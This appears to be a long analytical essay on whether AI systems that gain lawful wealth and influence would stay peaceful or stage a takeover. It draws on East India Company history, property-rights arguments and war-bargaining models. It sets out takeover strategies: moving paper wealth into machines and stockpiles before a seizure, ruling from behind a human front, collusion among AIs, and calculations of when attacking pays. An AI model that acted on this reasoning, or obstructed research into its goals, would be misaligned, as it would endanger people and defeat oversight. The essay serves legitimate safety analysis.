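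Richard Ngo raised a different objection to Christiano's scenario. He argued that the AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should watch one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them to world leaders, who could perhaps all stage coups on the same day without anyone being able to stop them, but who are unlikely to do so. Wei Dai answered that he wasn't sure of Christiano's reasoning either, but that an AI might still prefer a catastrophe if it could gain influence faster or more surely that way. It might also expect that humans would otherwise organise and take back what they had lost, or that frightened humans would hand it more power to deal with the crisis.

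Dai also doubted that a simultaneous turn would need much coordination. He gave the example of China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders took power at around the same time. He thought today's leaders don't attempt coups mainly because they would gain little they don't already have. Ngo replied that the difficulty of coordinating depended on how powerful each AI was. It would be hard for enough AIs to join forces against the rest if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He thought AIs would probably eventually become powerful enough for this to be easy, but he was very uncertain.

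When Ngo returned to the post later, he lowered his confidence in the scenario because it was vague. He could not tell what the failing systems would be doing, or why society could recover from some shocks and not others. He also asked whether AIs would need to control armies, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough. These complaints are reasonable, and part of an answer depends on which of its assets an AI could still use once the law was no longer enforced.

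### What survives the end of the law

A share gives its holder part of a company's profits only if managers pay dividends and courts make them do it. A contract to deliver grain is worth nothing if the buyer can ignore it. An AI that overthrew the legal order would therefore destroy part of the wealth that had paid for the attempt. Christiano contrasts increasing one's wealth on paper, which is easy to measure, with increasing one's effective control over resources, which is hard to measure. He was describing investors whose AI advisers deceive them, but the distinction applies to an AI's own holdings too.

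| Asset | What it depends on | What is left after the law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Money, shares and contracts | Banks, courts and other people's willingness to pay | Very little, except what the AI has already bought |
| Military or administrative office | Human obedience and access to machines | The title lapses, but access may continue |
| Human allies | What each person hopes for or fears | Those who valued the law mostly leave |
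| Computing power | Electricity, cooling and replacement chips | It works while supplies last |
| Robots and factories | Energy, parts and control of their software | They work while supplies last, and some can defend the rest |
| Private information | Being secret and up to date | All of it, with value that falls as people change their plans |
| Dependence on the AI | A lack of substitutes | It may increase as other suppliers stop working |

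The AI's physical assets would be vulnerable because a coup could cut off the suppliers of chips and spare parts that its machines need. In another discussion of decisive strategic advantage, one participant used the example of Germany in 1939 transported back to 1910. A critic replied that Germany's ability to make war would collapse almost at once, because it relied on trade and logistics that did not exist in 1910. The AI would likewise need large stocks of nearly everything, or its own means of producing it, for its factories to be a lasting asset.

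In the blog post *“The Internationalists” and making war illegal*, Seliger (2022) argues that no invader can steal Apple or Google, because nearly all of their value is in their people, who would flee, and their systems, which would fall apart. He has states in mind, and the argument is weaker for an AI that already runs the company. If an AI running a freight company revolted, it would still have the software that plans the routes, because it is that software. But it would lose many of the company's drivers and engineers, along with customers who had other suppliers.

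An AI planning a seizure has a reason to convert its paper wealth, such as shares and contracts, into things it could still use if the law collapsed. It has to do this while the law still protects the purchases. Suppose its lawful holdings are worth 100, with 80 in paper wealth and 20 in machines under its control. After a collapse, it would keep only the 20. If it first spends 40 of its paper wealth on stockpiles and robots that are worth only 30 in ordinary business, its lawful holdings fall to 90. But it would then keep 50 after a collapse, more than twice what it would have kept otherwise.

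Auditors could check whether an AI overpays for assets, since one interested only in profit would rarely pay 40 for something worth 30. An AI that feared confiscation would also overpay. Even so, an unexplained shift from financial assets to machines and stockpiles would be a better warning than growth, because every successful company grows.

None of this restrains an AI that can seize power while keeping the legal system intact. In the bloodless version of Christiano's scenario, leaders keep their nominal authority while the institutions under them stop obeying. Courts could keep enforcing contracts, and the AI's shares would keep their value. Such a takeover would destroy little of what success is worth, so the break-even chance of winning would be lower. Legal wealth therefore discourages open violence much more than it discourages taking control from behind a human front. This may be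 why the best-known historical case of a trader becoming a ruler involved both violence and a human front.

### Bengal, Java and Dejima

In 1717 the Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar allowed the English East India Company to trade in Bengal without paying customs duties, in return for 3,000 rupees a year. The company was already a large buyer of Bengal's cloth, and the exemption gave it a lawful advantage over local merchants. Its employees then abused the exemption by using the company's passes for their private trade and selling passes to merchants who had no right to them. This cost the nawab, Bengal's ruler, a good deal of revenue.

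A new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected to this and to the company's work on its fortifications. In 1756 he captured its base at Calcutta. The company sent troops under Robert Clive from Madras, where it had built up an army during its wars with the French. Clive retook Calcutta in January 1757, then made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. The Jagat Seths, the banking family that helped finance the court, supported the agreement. At Plassey that June, Clive had about 3,000 men against an army that historians usually put at around 50,000, but much of that army stood aside. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the company and its officers enormous sums.

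In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. This came 48 years after the customs privilege. The company never had to abolish the existing order. It kept a nawab in place and held its tax rights as a lawful grant from an emperor who was in no position to refuse.

The company had several of the assets in the table. Through trade, it had learned which courtiers were discontented and which bankers might help. Its money and credit made it a useful partner for them, and Bengal's merchants had come to rely on the silver that European companies brought to pay for cloth. These advantages made the seizure much easier. But the soldiers came from Madras, beyond the nawab's reach, and the 1717 grant hadn't paid for them. Without those soldiers, the company might not have recovered after the nawab captured Calcutta.

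Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the company acted as a government long before Plassey, running courts, raising taxes and keeping soldiers in its own settlements. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal Empire, lost, and paid a fine to be allowed back. So the company had already tried force once and failed when it received the grant of 1717. On this reading, as pessimists would expect, the main change by 1757 was that force was more likely to succeed, because the empire had weakened and the company had an army nearby.

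The Dutch East India Company had a similar start on Java. Around 1610 it obtained permission from the ruler of Jayakarta, a port in the west of the island, to build a warehouse. It later fortified the site, and in 1619 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, destroyed the town and built Batavia, now Jakarta, in its place. In the 1670s the company supplied troops to help the king of Mataram, the strongest state on Java, fight a rebellion, and in return it received trading rights and a claim on the revenue of his ports. Over the following decades it became the main power on the island.

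The same company acted very differently in Japan, though the same charter from the Dutch state allowed it to wage war and build forts. It began trading there in 1609 with the permission of the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan. After a Dutch governor on Taiwan quarrelled with Japanese merchants in 1628, the shogunate stopped the company's trade. The company handed the governor over in 1632, and the Japanese confined him until 1636. In 1640 officials objected to the Christian date on a new Dutch warehouse and ordered the company to pull the building down, which it did. The following year the officials moved its staff to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, where a handful of Dutchmen lived under guard. The Dutch remained there for more than two centuries.

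Adam Clulow, in *The Company and the Shogun* (2014), describes how the Dutch in Japan gave up their claims to sovereign powers and presented themselves as loyal vassals of the shogun. Theirs was still the same kind of company, and it still ruled Batavia at the time of the warehouse order.

The clearest difference was who held military power locally. The Tokugawa had united Japan by 1615, and no rival lord could offer the Dutch an alliance worth the risk. In Bengal and Mataram, ambitious men were looking for an armed partner. The shogunate also took away privileges early and often, even over something as small as a date on a wall. It could risk losing Dutch trade because Chinese merchants also brought goods to Nagasaki. The nawab of Bengal let grievances build up for decades and then tried to settle them all at once, by which time the company had an army.

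This supports a fairly precise version of the pessimist claim. Trading privileges became dangerous where the host was divided and the trader could bring in force from outside, but similar privileges stayed harmless for two centuries where the host could easily withdraw them. For AI, the equivalent of Madras might be computing power in another country, or robots that the AI controls under somebody else's name. The equivalent of Tokugawa policy would be keeping rival suppliers, inspecting often and refusing the AI any fortifications of its own.

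However, Japan differed from Bengal in more than one way. The Dutch had little chance of conquering Japan, and they also earned a great deal from buying its silver and copper. An optimist can say they stayed peaceful because lawful trade was worth more to them than a war, and a pessimist can say it was because they would have lost. Both explanations fit what happened at Dejima, so we can't tell from this case which one restrained the company.

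### How much the comparison can carry

Barnett's main reply to the colonial comparison is that colonialism is better understood as war between independent societies with different legal systems and little shared history. AIs, he argues, would develop within human institutions and inherit them, and humans would keep substantial legal rights. He also thinks that colonising Africa was probably not very profitable for Europeans, and that present-day trade is better even from a selfish point of view. He accepts that war can easily break out when one side is irrational, unwilling to compromise or wrong about its chance of winning.

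Barnett's reply fits Spain's conquest of the Aztecs better than it fits Bengal. By 1757 the English company had held a Mughal grant for forty years, and its conquest ended with another grant. It understood the local rules well enough to exploit them. But Barnett is right that it was never fully subject to that legal order. Its charter, shareholders and navy were in England, where the nawab could not have reached them even if he had won at Plassey. An AI with copies in several countries would be in a position closer to the company's than one whose only computers were in one country, which would be much weaker.

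Another participant in the same discussion argued that AIs wouldn't need to unite to take control of human institutions, since Spain could conquer the New World while squabbling with England. The English company also made its conquests in Bengal amid a European rivalry, capturing a French settlement there three months before Plassey, while Britain and France were at war. Rivalry among AIs might therefore protect humans less than it seems to. But it could also give humans allies, and the shogunate benefited from competition between Dutch and Chinese merchants.

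Two cases aren't enough to estimate how often lawful traders become conquerors, though they show that this can happen and offer some evidence about the conditions for it. People remember the East India Company because it took over a country. England's Levant Company traded in the Ottoman Empire for more than two hundred years under privileges from the sultan and conquered nothing. Counting only famous conquests would make trade look far more dangerous than it was.

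Cases from within a single legal order might be a better guide. Barnett accepts revolutions as a reasonable comparison, and in the same outline he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%. Dai's warlords fit the freight system more closely than Clive does. A government had appointed and armed them as officers, and they kept their troops when it could no longer command them. The Dutch at Dejima never ran Japan's granaries or led its soldiers. A state that gave both jobs to AI systems would be relying on insiders, and frequent inspections like those at Dejima would do little to protect it.

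## Why an AI might stop at lawful influence

The Dutch at Dejima had little hope of conquering Japan, so their good behaviour doesn't show how an AI would act if it could probably win. Barnett expects that most AIs would still obey the law. In a short post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in April 2024, he wrote that misaligned AIs would probably campaign for legal rights, then get jobs and trade their labour for property. He compared them to genetically engineered humans, whom he would expect to work within existing institutions even if they became far cleverer and more persuasive than everyone else.

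That comparison doesn't settle much, because engineered humans would still have human brains and human parents. Barnett's reasons matter more, and his posts give at least six: a capable AI can earn what it wants; fighting is wasteful and risky; an AI gains little by defeating the weak; property law protects AIs as well as people; AIs that will become obsolete want a norm against robbing the obsolete; and rival AIs would prevent any single one from winning. Any of these might be enough to restrain an AI, but each fails under different conditions.

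### What an AI could earn

The abilities that would help an AI win a war would also make it rich in peacetime, because an AI that is very good at its work can charge a lot for it. If the law had let the freight system own shares, it could have saved for ten years and bought the company when the investors decided to sell.

An AI can earn a lot by selling its skills only while those skills are scarce. One critic pointed out to Barnett that other developers could train competing AIs. If forty companies offer equally good freight systems, customers will pay little more than the cost of running the computers. The AI would then be fairly poor despite being extremely capable.

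An AI may want something that nobody can sell it. Another reader imagined an AI that wants a hotter planet while humans cap the average temperature. Everyone shares one atmosphere, so nobody can sell the AI a warmer one. It could lobby for a higher cap, but if people refuse, it gets almost nothing from staying lawful, however rich it becomes. Even a small chance of winning a fight would then tempt it. The same is true of an AI that wants no rival AI ever to exist. Barnett's argument works best for goals that an AI can satisfy with its own property, without anyone else having to change.

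Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over harm. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future trades if it attacked.

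Suppose an AI gets 3 units of value a year from trade. If it cheats its partners, it gets 5 in the first year but only 1 in each later year, because nobody will trade with it again. It gains 2 once and then loses 2 every year, so it should keep trading if it cares nearly as much about next year as about this one. But after a successful takeover, nobody could punish it by refusing to trade. If the takeover brought it 4 units a year from then on, it would do better every year than it would by trading. The prospect of future trade therefore deters conquest much less effectively than it deters cheating.

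Humans also need something to sell. On a forum page about Salib and Goldstein's paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether humans keep an absolute advantage in producing some goods (they do it better than AIs) or at least a comparative advantage (they give up less than AIs would by doing it). A comparative advantage always makes some gain from trade possible, but the gain can be too small to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but farmers sold most of them because the work no longer paid for their hay.

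### Whether a war would be worth the damage

Barnett's second reason is that war destroys things the winner could have used, and the attacker may lose. Planning a war is also dangerous, because any ally might expose the plot. If an AI needs ten allies and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the plot has a 40% chance of being exposed before the war begins. With fifty allies, the chance is 92%. An AI that recruited only copies of itself might be much less likely to be exposed, though Barnett doubts that copies would automatically side with each other.

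A critic replied that the damage from a war on Earth would be trivial compared with what an AI could gain by building collectors around the Sun, even if it needed 50 years to rebuild. Whether a 50-year delay is trivial depends on how patient the AI is. If it values a benefit 5% less for each year of delay, a gain that arrives 50 years late is worth only about 8% as much. If it discounts by 0.1% a year, the gain keeps about 95% of its value.

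An AI might also expand into space lawfully, however, so the size of space isn't by itself a reason for war. War gains the AI only what it couldn't have had peacefully. Suppose the patient AI could lawfully obtain 99.9% of the solar system's resources. War would gain it the remaining 0.1% but lose it 5% through delay, so it would do better to stay at peace. If humans insisted on keeping half, it would do better to fight, provided it was likely enough to win. The critic's argument is therefore strongest when humans try to keep a large share of space for themselves or refuse to let AIs leave Earth.

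The third reason is that the weak own so little that robbing them gains almost nothing. Barnett says Jeff Bezos has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker, who is no threat to him and has almost nothing worth taking. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the opposite in a 2024 essay about why superintelligent AIs would not spare Earth a little sunlight. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, which is $77. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

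Both analogies are accurate, since rich people seldom rob the poor of small sums and seldom give small sums to everyone who asks. An AI that had to invade Earth to get its sunlight would be like Bezos deciding whether to rob someone of a small sum. But an AI building collectors all the way around the Sun would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, which is closer to making a gift. Few laws today would clearly require that gap. Humans would need to secure such a law early, while they could still bargain for it.

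Humans are also more dangerous to an AI than Barnett's comparison allows, because they can build a rival AI with different goals, whereas a minimum-wage worker can't create a second Bezos. In the February 2026 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) gave this as a main reason early AIs might want to kill people, along with the possibility that people would stop them from acting. Assadi, who wrote *The case for AI property rights*, replied that secure property would change this incentive. It would certainly make a rival less frightening, since a rival that obeyed the law couldn't take what the first AI owned. It wouldn't help an AI that expected the rival to break the law or outcompete it. But to prevent a rival, even that AI would need to control only the chip factories and AI laboratories, which it might do by lobbying for strict licences.

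### The fear of being next

Guive argues from the example of Alaska, whose residents own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and could win a war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder whether their property would be taken next. Even owners who kept their property would lose, because other people would stop working and investing. An AI that owned shares and bonds would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if no human did any useful work.

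His main evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to take over industry, seize crops and end private trade. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, just after a world war, and the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. As Filan objected, robbing humans who produced nothing would remove no workers.

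Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer match. Under the American occupation, the government bought about a third of the country's farmland, mostly from landlords who lived on rent, and sold it to the tenants. It paid fixed prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. Other owners kept investing, and the economy grew very quickly over the next two decades. Guive could fairly answer that the landlords kept their lives, their votes and their other property, and that everyone knew where the reform would stop. Still, the reform suggests that a society can take a great deal from people who live on rent without frightening everybody else. If humans lived on rents in an economy run by AIs, an orderly confiscation might be more likely than a massacre.

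In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the property argument. They say AIs could keep property law among themselves and still leave humans out of it, just as humans didn't respect the property of dodos or even of other human cultures. Barnett and colleagues complained in 2025 that the book lacks the evidence needed to support its title, and the dodo example is only an analogy. Barnett answers that animals can't sign contracts or share a legal system with us. Guive adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, although Amazon is far better at organising people and money.

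Filan objected that if fear of setting a bad precedent worked, people would treat pigs well so that AIs would later treat people well. Guive answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. He also thought it mattered that animals don't follow a norm against killing. But Filan noted that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, so knowing about the argument has not been enough to change how most of them behave.

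Guive's answer about other human cultures is that conquerors usually leave much of the property where it is. An adviser named Yelü Chucai, for example, persuaded the Mongols to tax the farmers of northern China instead of turning their fields into pasture. His argument worked because the farmers had a harvest to tax. Guive treats the removal of the Cherokee as a damaging mistake. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, the Cherokee had taken up modern farming, which needed less land, so they could have sold the rest. Andrew Jackson's government drove them out anyway, which gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight.

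This history also poses a problem for Guive's argument. The Cherokee had treaties, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land away by lottery anyway. There is little sign that white landowners in Georgia feared losing their own land too. They saw themselves as different from the Cherokee and trusted that this difference would keep protecting them. If AIs saw a similar difference between AIs and humans, robbing humans would alarm them much less than Guive supposes.

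Guive recognises the danger of a clear line between AIs and humans. He thinks denying AIs rights would help draw one, as slavery did in Haiti, where the new ruler ordered the killing of the French in 1804. He would rather have AIs and humans mixed in many companies with many owners, so that no obvious boundary exists. He concludes that his proposal works much better if AI develops gradually.

### The last generation

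The norm against robbing those who are no longer useful might hold even where other protections fail. Guive asked Filan to imagine three kinds of AI, all more capable than humans and each more capable than the last. The weakest kind still does useful work today, but one day it will have only its savings. If it joins in robbing humans because they are useless, it supports a rule that stronger AIs can later use against it. Barnett makes the same argument about people over 80, whom younger voters could easily rob but don't, partly because they expect to be old themselves.

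One objector called this naive, because a single AI's theft would barely weaken the norm, so each AI would steal and hope the others didn't. Barnett answered that police deal with single thieves, but that taking everything from a whole class of owners requires a joint decision, and everyone who joins in knows what precedent they are setting.

A different critic saw a more serious problem. At some point, someone will probably learn how to align new AIs with their makers. AIs that could do this would build successors that wanted to protect them. With no reason to fear the next generation, they would no longer need the norm and could rob everyone who came before them. If everybody knew in advance which generation this would be, the norm could collapse much earlier. The generation just before it would gain no protection from behaving well, so it would have no reason to do so, and the same reasoning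 would apply to each earlier generation, back to the first.

Uncertainty can prevent that collapse. Suppose an AI has savings worth 60 and would gain 5 from helping to rob humans, but taking part would make a later, uncontrolled generation 50 percentage points more likely to rob the AI. If such a generation comes, the AI's expected loss from taking part is 30, so it should refuse whenever it thinks the chance of that generation coming is above one in six.

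Barnett doubts that any AI could get that chance down to zero. He argues that alignment comes in degrees, and that even his own values differ slightly from the ones he held the day before. The critic expects the remaining errors to shrink quickly with each generation, until almost nothing of value is lost. Neither has evidence about AIs aligning other AIs at that level. But the AI in the example only needs to get the risk below one in six, which it could do with methods that are far from perfect.

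When Filan asked what would happen once AI progress ran out, Guive also said that an AI with the best possible engineering might still lose its work to changing fashions, as one kind of toy bracelet replaces another. AIs might also want to retire, though he put little weight on this. He conceded that if people could guarantee that AIs stayed aligned for good, property rights would add much less, since human safety wouldn't depend on them. The norm is therefore useful mainly while humans can't reliably align AIs and AIs can't reliably align their successors. It would fail if AIs solved alignment before humans did.

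The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for relying on law instead of shared values. In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", he compared humans to people choosing a country to retire to, who need its citizens to respect their property but not to share their tastes. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and every system those built, would keep benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed that older generations instead pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties, and enforce those contracts. He thought this would be easier and safer, and that it had many historical precedents. Such a contract could protect humans from the last generation too, but only if someone stronger than that generation still enforced it.

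### Rival AIs as police and as partners

Barnett's sixth reason is that no AI would be strong enough to win alone. He points out that a few people hold much of the wealth, a few nations much of the power and a few companies much of the revenue, but a single holder rarely has more than 80%. He therefore thinks it unlikely that one AI would control nearly everything.

The answer depends on which cases Barnett counts. One commenter suggested comparing biological species, among which humans hold nearly all the power. Governments are also an awkward case, because a stable state usually controls far more than 80% of the organised force within its borders. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Barnett's thread, agreed that a global treacherous turn was not very likely, but thought it likely enough to deserve serious precautions.

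Guive says property rights would protect nobody if a single AI became dominant, because an AI with no equals doesn't need to coordinate with others or earn their trust. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips, at 5–10%. Property rights would also fail if AIs could cooperate perfectly. He doubts they will, because AIs may hide what they know from each other and can't fully inspect the neural networks of the AIs whose promises they would rely on. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but either could hide a flaw in it.

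AIs could rob humans without cooperating perfectly, though. Suppose four AIs and humanity each own a fifth of the world's wealth. If the AIs split the human share, each goes from 20% to 25% and becomes a quarter richer. They come out ahead only if the mistrust caused by the robbery shrinks the economy by less than 20%. If humans own just 1%, each AI becomes only about 1% richer, and the robbery is a loss if output falls by more than 1%. Humans would therefore be safer from this kind of theft if they owned a smaller share of the wealth.

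The size of that fall depends on whether the weaker AIs feel threatened. Guive suggested to Filan that they might go on a general strike if humans were robbed. Filan imagined superior AIs doing 60% of the world's work and weaker ones doing 40%. The superior AIs could kill the weaker ones, he said, and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Conquering Alaska, by contrast, doesn't produce more copies of the conqueror. Guive replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers, and that some simple work will always suit small models, so the conquerors would have to rebuild them. Filan thought people might make valuable computers very hard to break. Both treated this as an open question.

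AIs might also act as police. Guive thinks they would have reason to stop each other from robbing humans, just as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land. Filan worried instead about a chain reaction in which each robbery makes the next more tempting. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting one. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is 39% with 100 such AIs and 92% with 500. Police that are only likely to respond would then have to succeed repeatedly.

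Rivals can also agree on rules that leave out everyone else. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the lands their sailors were reaching, without consulting the people who lived there. England never accepted the division, but its rivalry with Spain didn't stop either country from taking land in the Americas. AIs could compete just as hard over who gets the largest share of human property. Competition protects humans if at least one strong AI does better by defending them than by taking their property too, perhaps because it has human customers or allies, or a contract it expects a court to enforce. Spain's rivals sometimes allied with indigenous peoples for similar reasons, but the alliances often ended when the rivalry did.

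### What "secure" has to mean

Most of these arguments assume that an AI can keep what it earns. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that legal protection would let AIs state their real goals and negotiate openly. A short formula can show how much protection they would need.

Suppose victory would give an AI one unit of value every year, for ever. The AI discounts the future at a rate r, so that with r at 5% it values next year's unit about 5% less than this year's. An endless stream of one unit a year is then worth 1/r. Staying lawful gives it a fraction y of that yearly value, but only until it loses its position. The hazard of loss, h, is the yearly chance of losing it through shutdown, retraining, replacement or confiscation. This risk reduces the value of future years just as extra discounting would, so staying lawful is worth y/(r + h). If seizure succeeds with probability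 p and failure is worth nothing, seizure is worth p/r. Staying lawful is better when

y > p(1 + h/r)

With a discount rate of 5% and a 1% yearly hazard, y must exceed 96% if the chance of winning is 80%, and 36% if the chance is 30%.

An AI that seizes power could also lose it. If the yearly hazard of losing it is g, seizure is worth p/(r + g), and the condition becomes y > p(r + h)/(r + g). The table uses a discount rate, r, of 5%.

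| Yearly hazard to lawful position | Yearly hazard after victory | Lawful value needed if p is 30% | Lawful value needed if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 36% | 96% |
| 5% | 0% | 60% | 160%, which is impossible |
| 1% | 1% | 30% | 80% |
| 1% | 3% | about 23% | 60% |

If the two hazards are equal, they cancel out, and the AI compares y with its chance of winning. Rivals that might overthrow a conqueror therefore help keep an AI lawful even if they can't stop the first attack.

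The fraction y measures value, not wealth. An AI with a satiable goal could have a y of 98% while owning a small part of the world, and could then tolerate some hazard rather than seize power, even with a high chance of winning. The freight system's y is lower, at about 67%, because it valued an intact network at 60 and control of all transport at 90. With no hazard, seizure would become worthwhile at a 67% chance of winning. A 5% yearly chance that the investors replace it or sell the network would lower that threshold to 33%.

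A patient AI is more dangerous here because it cares about the distant years in which it will probably have lost its position. If the freight system discounted the future at 1% instead of 5%, the same 5% hazard would lower the figure to about 11%. As the earlier example showed, a patient AI also cares less about the delay a war would cause. Developers who want AIs to pursue very long projects may be making both problems worse.

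Faster thinking could also raise the hazard. One participant in the debate about Barnett's views argued that if wars and confiscations kept happening at their historical rate, but on a digital timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson raised a similar worry about a society of emulated human minds that might live through a thousand years in one ordinary year. Barnett replied that wars don't seem to have become more frequent as economic growth sped up, though he called the evidence tentative. An AI's own choice depends only on the ratio of the hazard to its discount rate. If both rose a hundredfold, its reasons for obeying the law would be unchanged, but humans would experience a hundred times as many upheavals in each calendar year.

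To lower its hazard, an AI could hire lawyers, but court orders protect it only if people enforce them. It could also acquire guards, its own power stations and control of the computers it runs on, but these would help it win a war too. Suppose the freight system starts with a 10% yearly hazard and a 2% chance of winning. It obeys, because its lawful value only has to exceed 6%. After some years of buying protection, its hazard is 5% and its chance of winning is 30%. It still obeys, because its lawful value is 67% and has to exceed 60%. With a private army, its hazard falls to 0.5%, but its chance of winning rises to 80%. Its lawful value is now below the 88% it needs, so it attacks, even though its lawful position is more secure than ever.

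Scholars of international relations call a related problem the security dilemma, in which one state's defences look to its neighbours like preparations for attack. For AIs, the solution would be protections that reduce their risk of losing what they have without adding much to their chance of winning a conflict. A trustee could keep a backup copy that the AI couldn't start itself, so that shutdown wouldn't destroy the AI. The law could require several independent bodies to approve any confiscation. States and rival AIs could promise to defend whoever was attacked first, which would make each AI safer, reduce its chance of conquest and make any victory harder to keep. Such a pact would hold only while its members preferred defending the victim to sharing what the attacker took.

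## Bargaining between humans and AIs while power shifts

An AI with lawful influence and the people around it would have to keep negotiating how much the AI may own, which posts it may hold, and who may switch it off. If both sides could find terms they preferred to a fight, and each could trust the other to keep them, neither would have a reason to attack. Political scientists have long asked why states fail to reach or keep such agreements. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies their answers to AI.

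### Why both sides should prefer a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars destroy things and that both sides know this beforehand. Whatever a war would decide, they would do better to agree on the same result in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Showing that a side might gain from fighting therefore doesn't explain a war unless one also shows why the two sides didn't find a bargain that both preferred. Fearon finds two obstacles to such a bargain convincing. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength that they have reason to misrepresent. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side can't convince the other that it will keep the deal later.

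Goldstein argues that both obstacles would be unusually large between humans and AIs. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around what people will do, and are about as powerful as people. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, so those systems would have little reason to bargain with us.

Suppose an AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of whatever the two sides are dividing. The AI expects p(1 − d) from fighting, so it should accept any larger share. Humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so they should let the AI have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20%, both sides expect to do better with a deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% than with a war.

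The upper end of this range should be the most that humans would concede, but Goldstein gives it as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what humans would expect to get from a war. In the example, that formula would put both ends at 0.4 and leave only one possible deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the correct range, which is always exactly d wide. The error doesn't affect Goldstein's argument, which is about why the two sides might fail to agree on a deal within the range.

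The bargaining range contains the deals that both sides, under threat, would prefer to war, and these deals can be very bad for humans. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning a war, they would give it between 72% and 92% of everything.

Disagreement about who would win can make a deal impossible. If war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are dividing, no split satisfies both when the AI rates its chance of winning more than 25 percentage points higher than the humans do. For example, an AI that thinks it has a 60% chance will want at least 48% of the total, but humans who think it has a 30% chance will concede at most 44%.

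Goldstein thinks gaps of this size are likely. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there have been no wars between humans and AIs to learn from. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. An AI could correct them by showing its strength, but this might provoke the crackdown it wants to avoid. For example, if the freight system proved that it can halt deliveries to a city, the investors would probably replace it.

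To reduce such disagreements, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities and more research into what happens inside AI systems. This would help if ignorance were the only problem, but Powell shows that better information can also bring war closer. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Germany partly because it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It went to war as it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Research that revealed an AI's real goals might likewise convince people to shut it down at once. That could be a very good reason for humans to do the research, but it would also give an AI with such goals a reason to obstruct it.

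### When the AI will be stronger next year

As an AI lawfully gains influence, its odds of winning a conflict with humans improve. Humans might be happy with today's terms but still expect the AI to demand better ones when it is stronger. They would then have a motive for preventive action, meaning an attack or crackdown before they lose more relative power.

In this example, humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 every year. Each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, and war would permanently destroy 20% of the pot. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now would give them an expected 0.72 a year (90% of 0.8). At this discount, an endless yearly stream is worth ten times its yearly amount, or 7.2.

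If humans wait, they can get at most the whole pot this year. Their share after that depends on the AI's new chance of winning and on which side can make a final offer. If the AI's chance rises to 30% and humans make the offers, they can keep the peace by conceding 0.24 a year. Waiting is then worth 1 + 9 × 0.76, or 7.84, so they should wait. If the AI makes the offers instead, it will leave humans only what they could get by fighting, which is 0.56 a year. Waiting is then worth 1 + 9 × 0.56, or 6.04, so they should attack now.

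The table shows how high the AI's chance of winning would have to rise by next year, from 10% today, for humans to prefer war now.

| Who makes the offers next year | War destroys 20% | War destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 39% | about 85% |
| The AI | about 14% | about 18.5% |

The figures for humans follow from the condition in Powell's main text, where the declining side makes the offers. Those for the AI come from a case in his appendix, where the growing side makes them. If humans can still set the terms, they can tolerate a big jump in the AI's strength, and a much bigger one if war would be more destructive, but if the AI sets the terms, even a small jump gives them a reason to fight. The freight system drafts nearly every document its owners sign, so it is probably closer to the case where the AI sets the terms.

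Both sides lose when humans attack for this reason. If the AI could guarantee humans 0.75 a year forever, they would prefer that to war, and the AI would get 0.25 a year instead of the 0.08 it could expect from fighting. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would like such a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising side was dominant.

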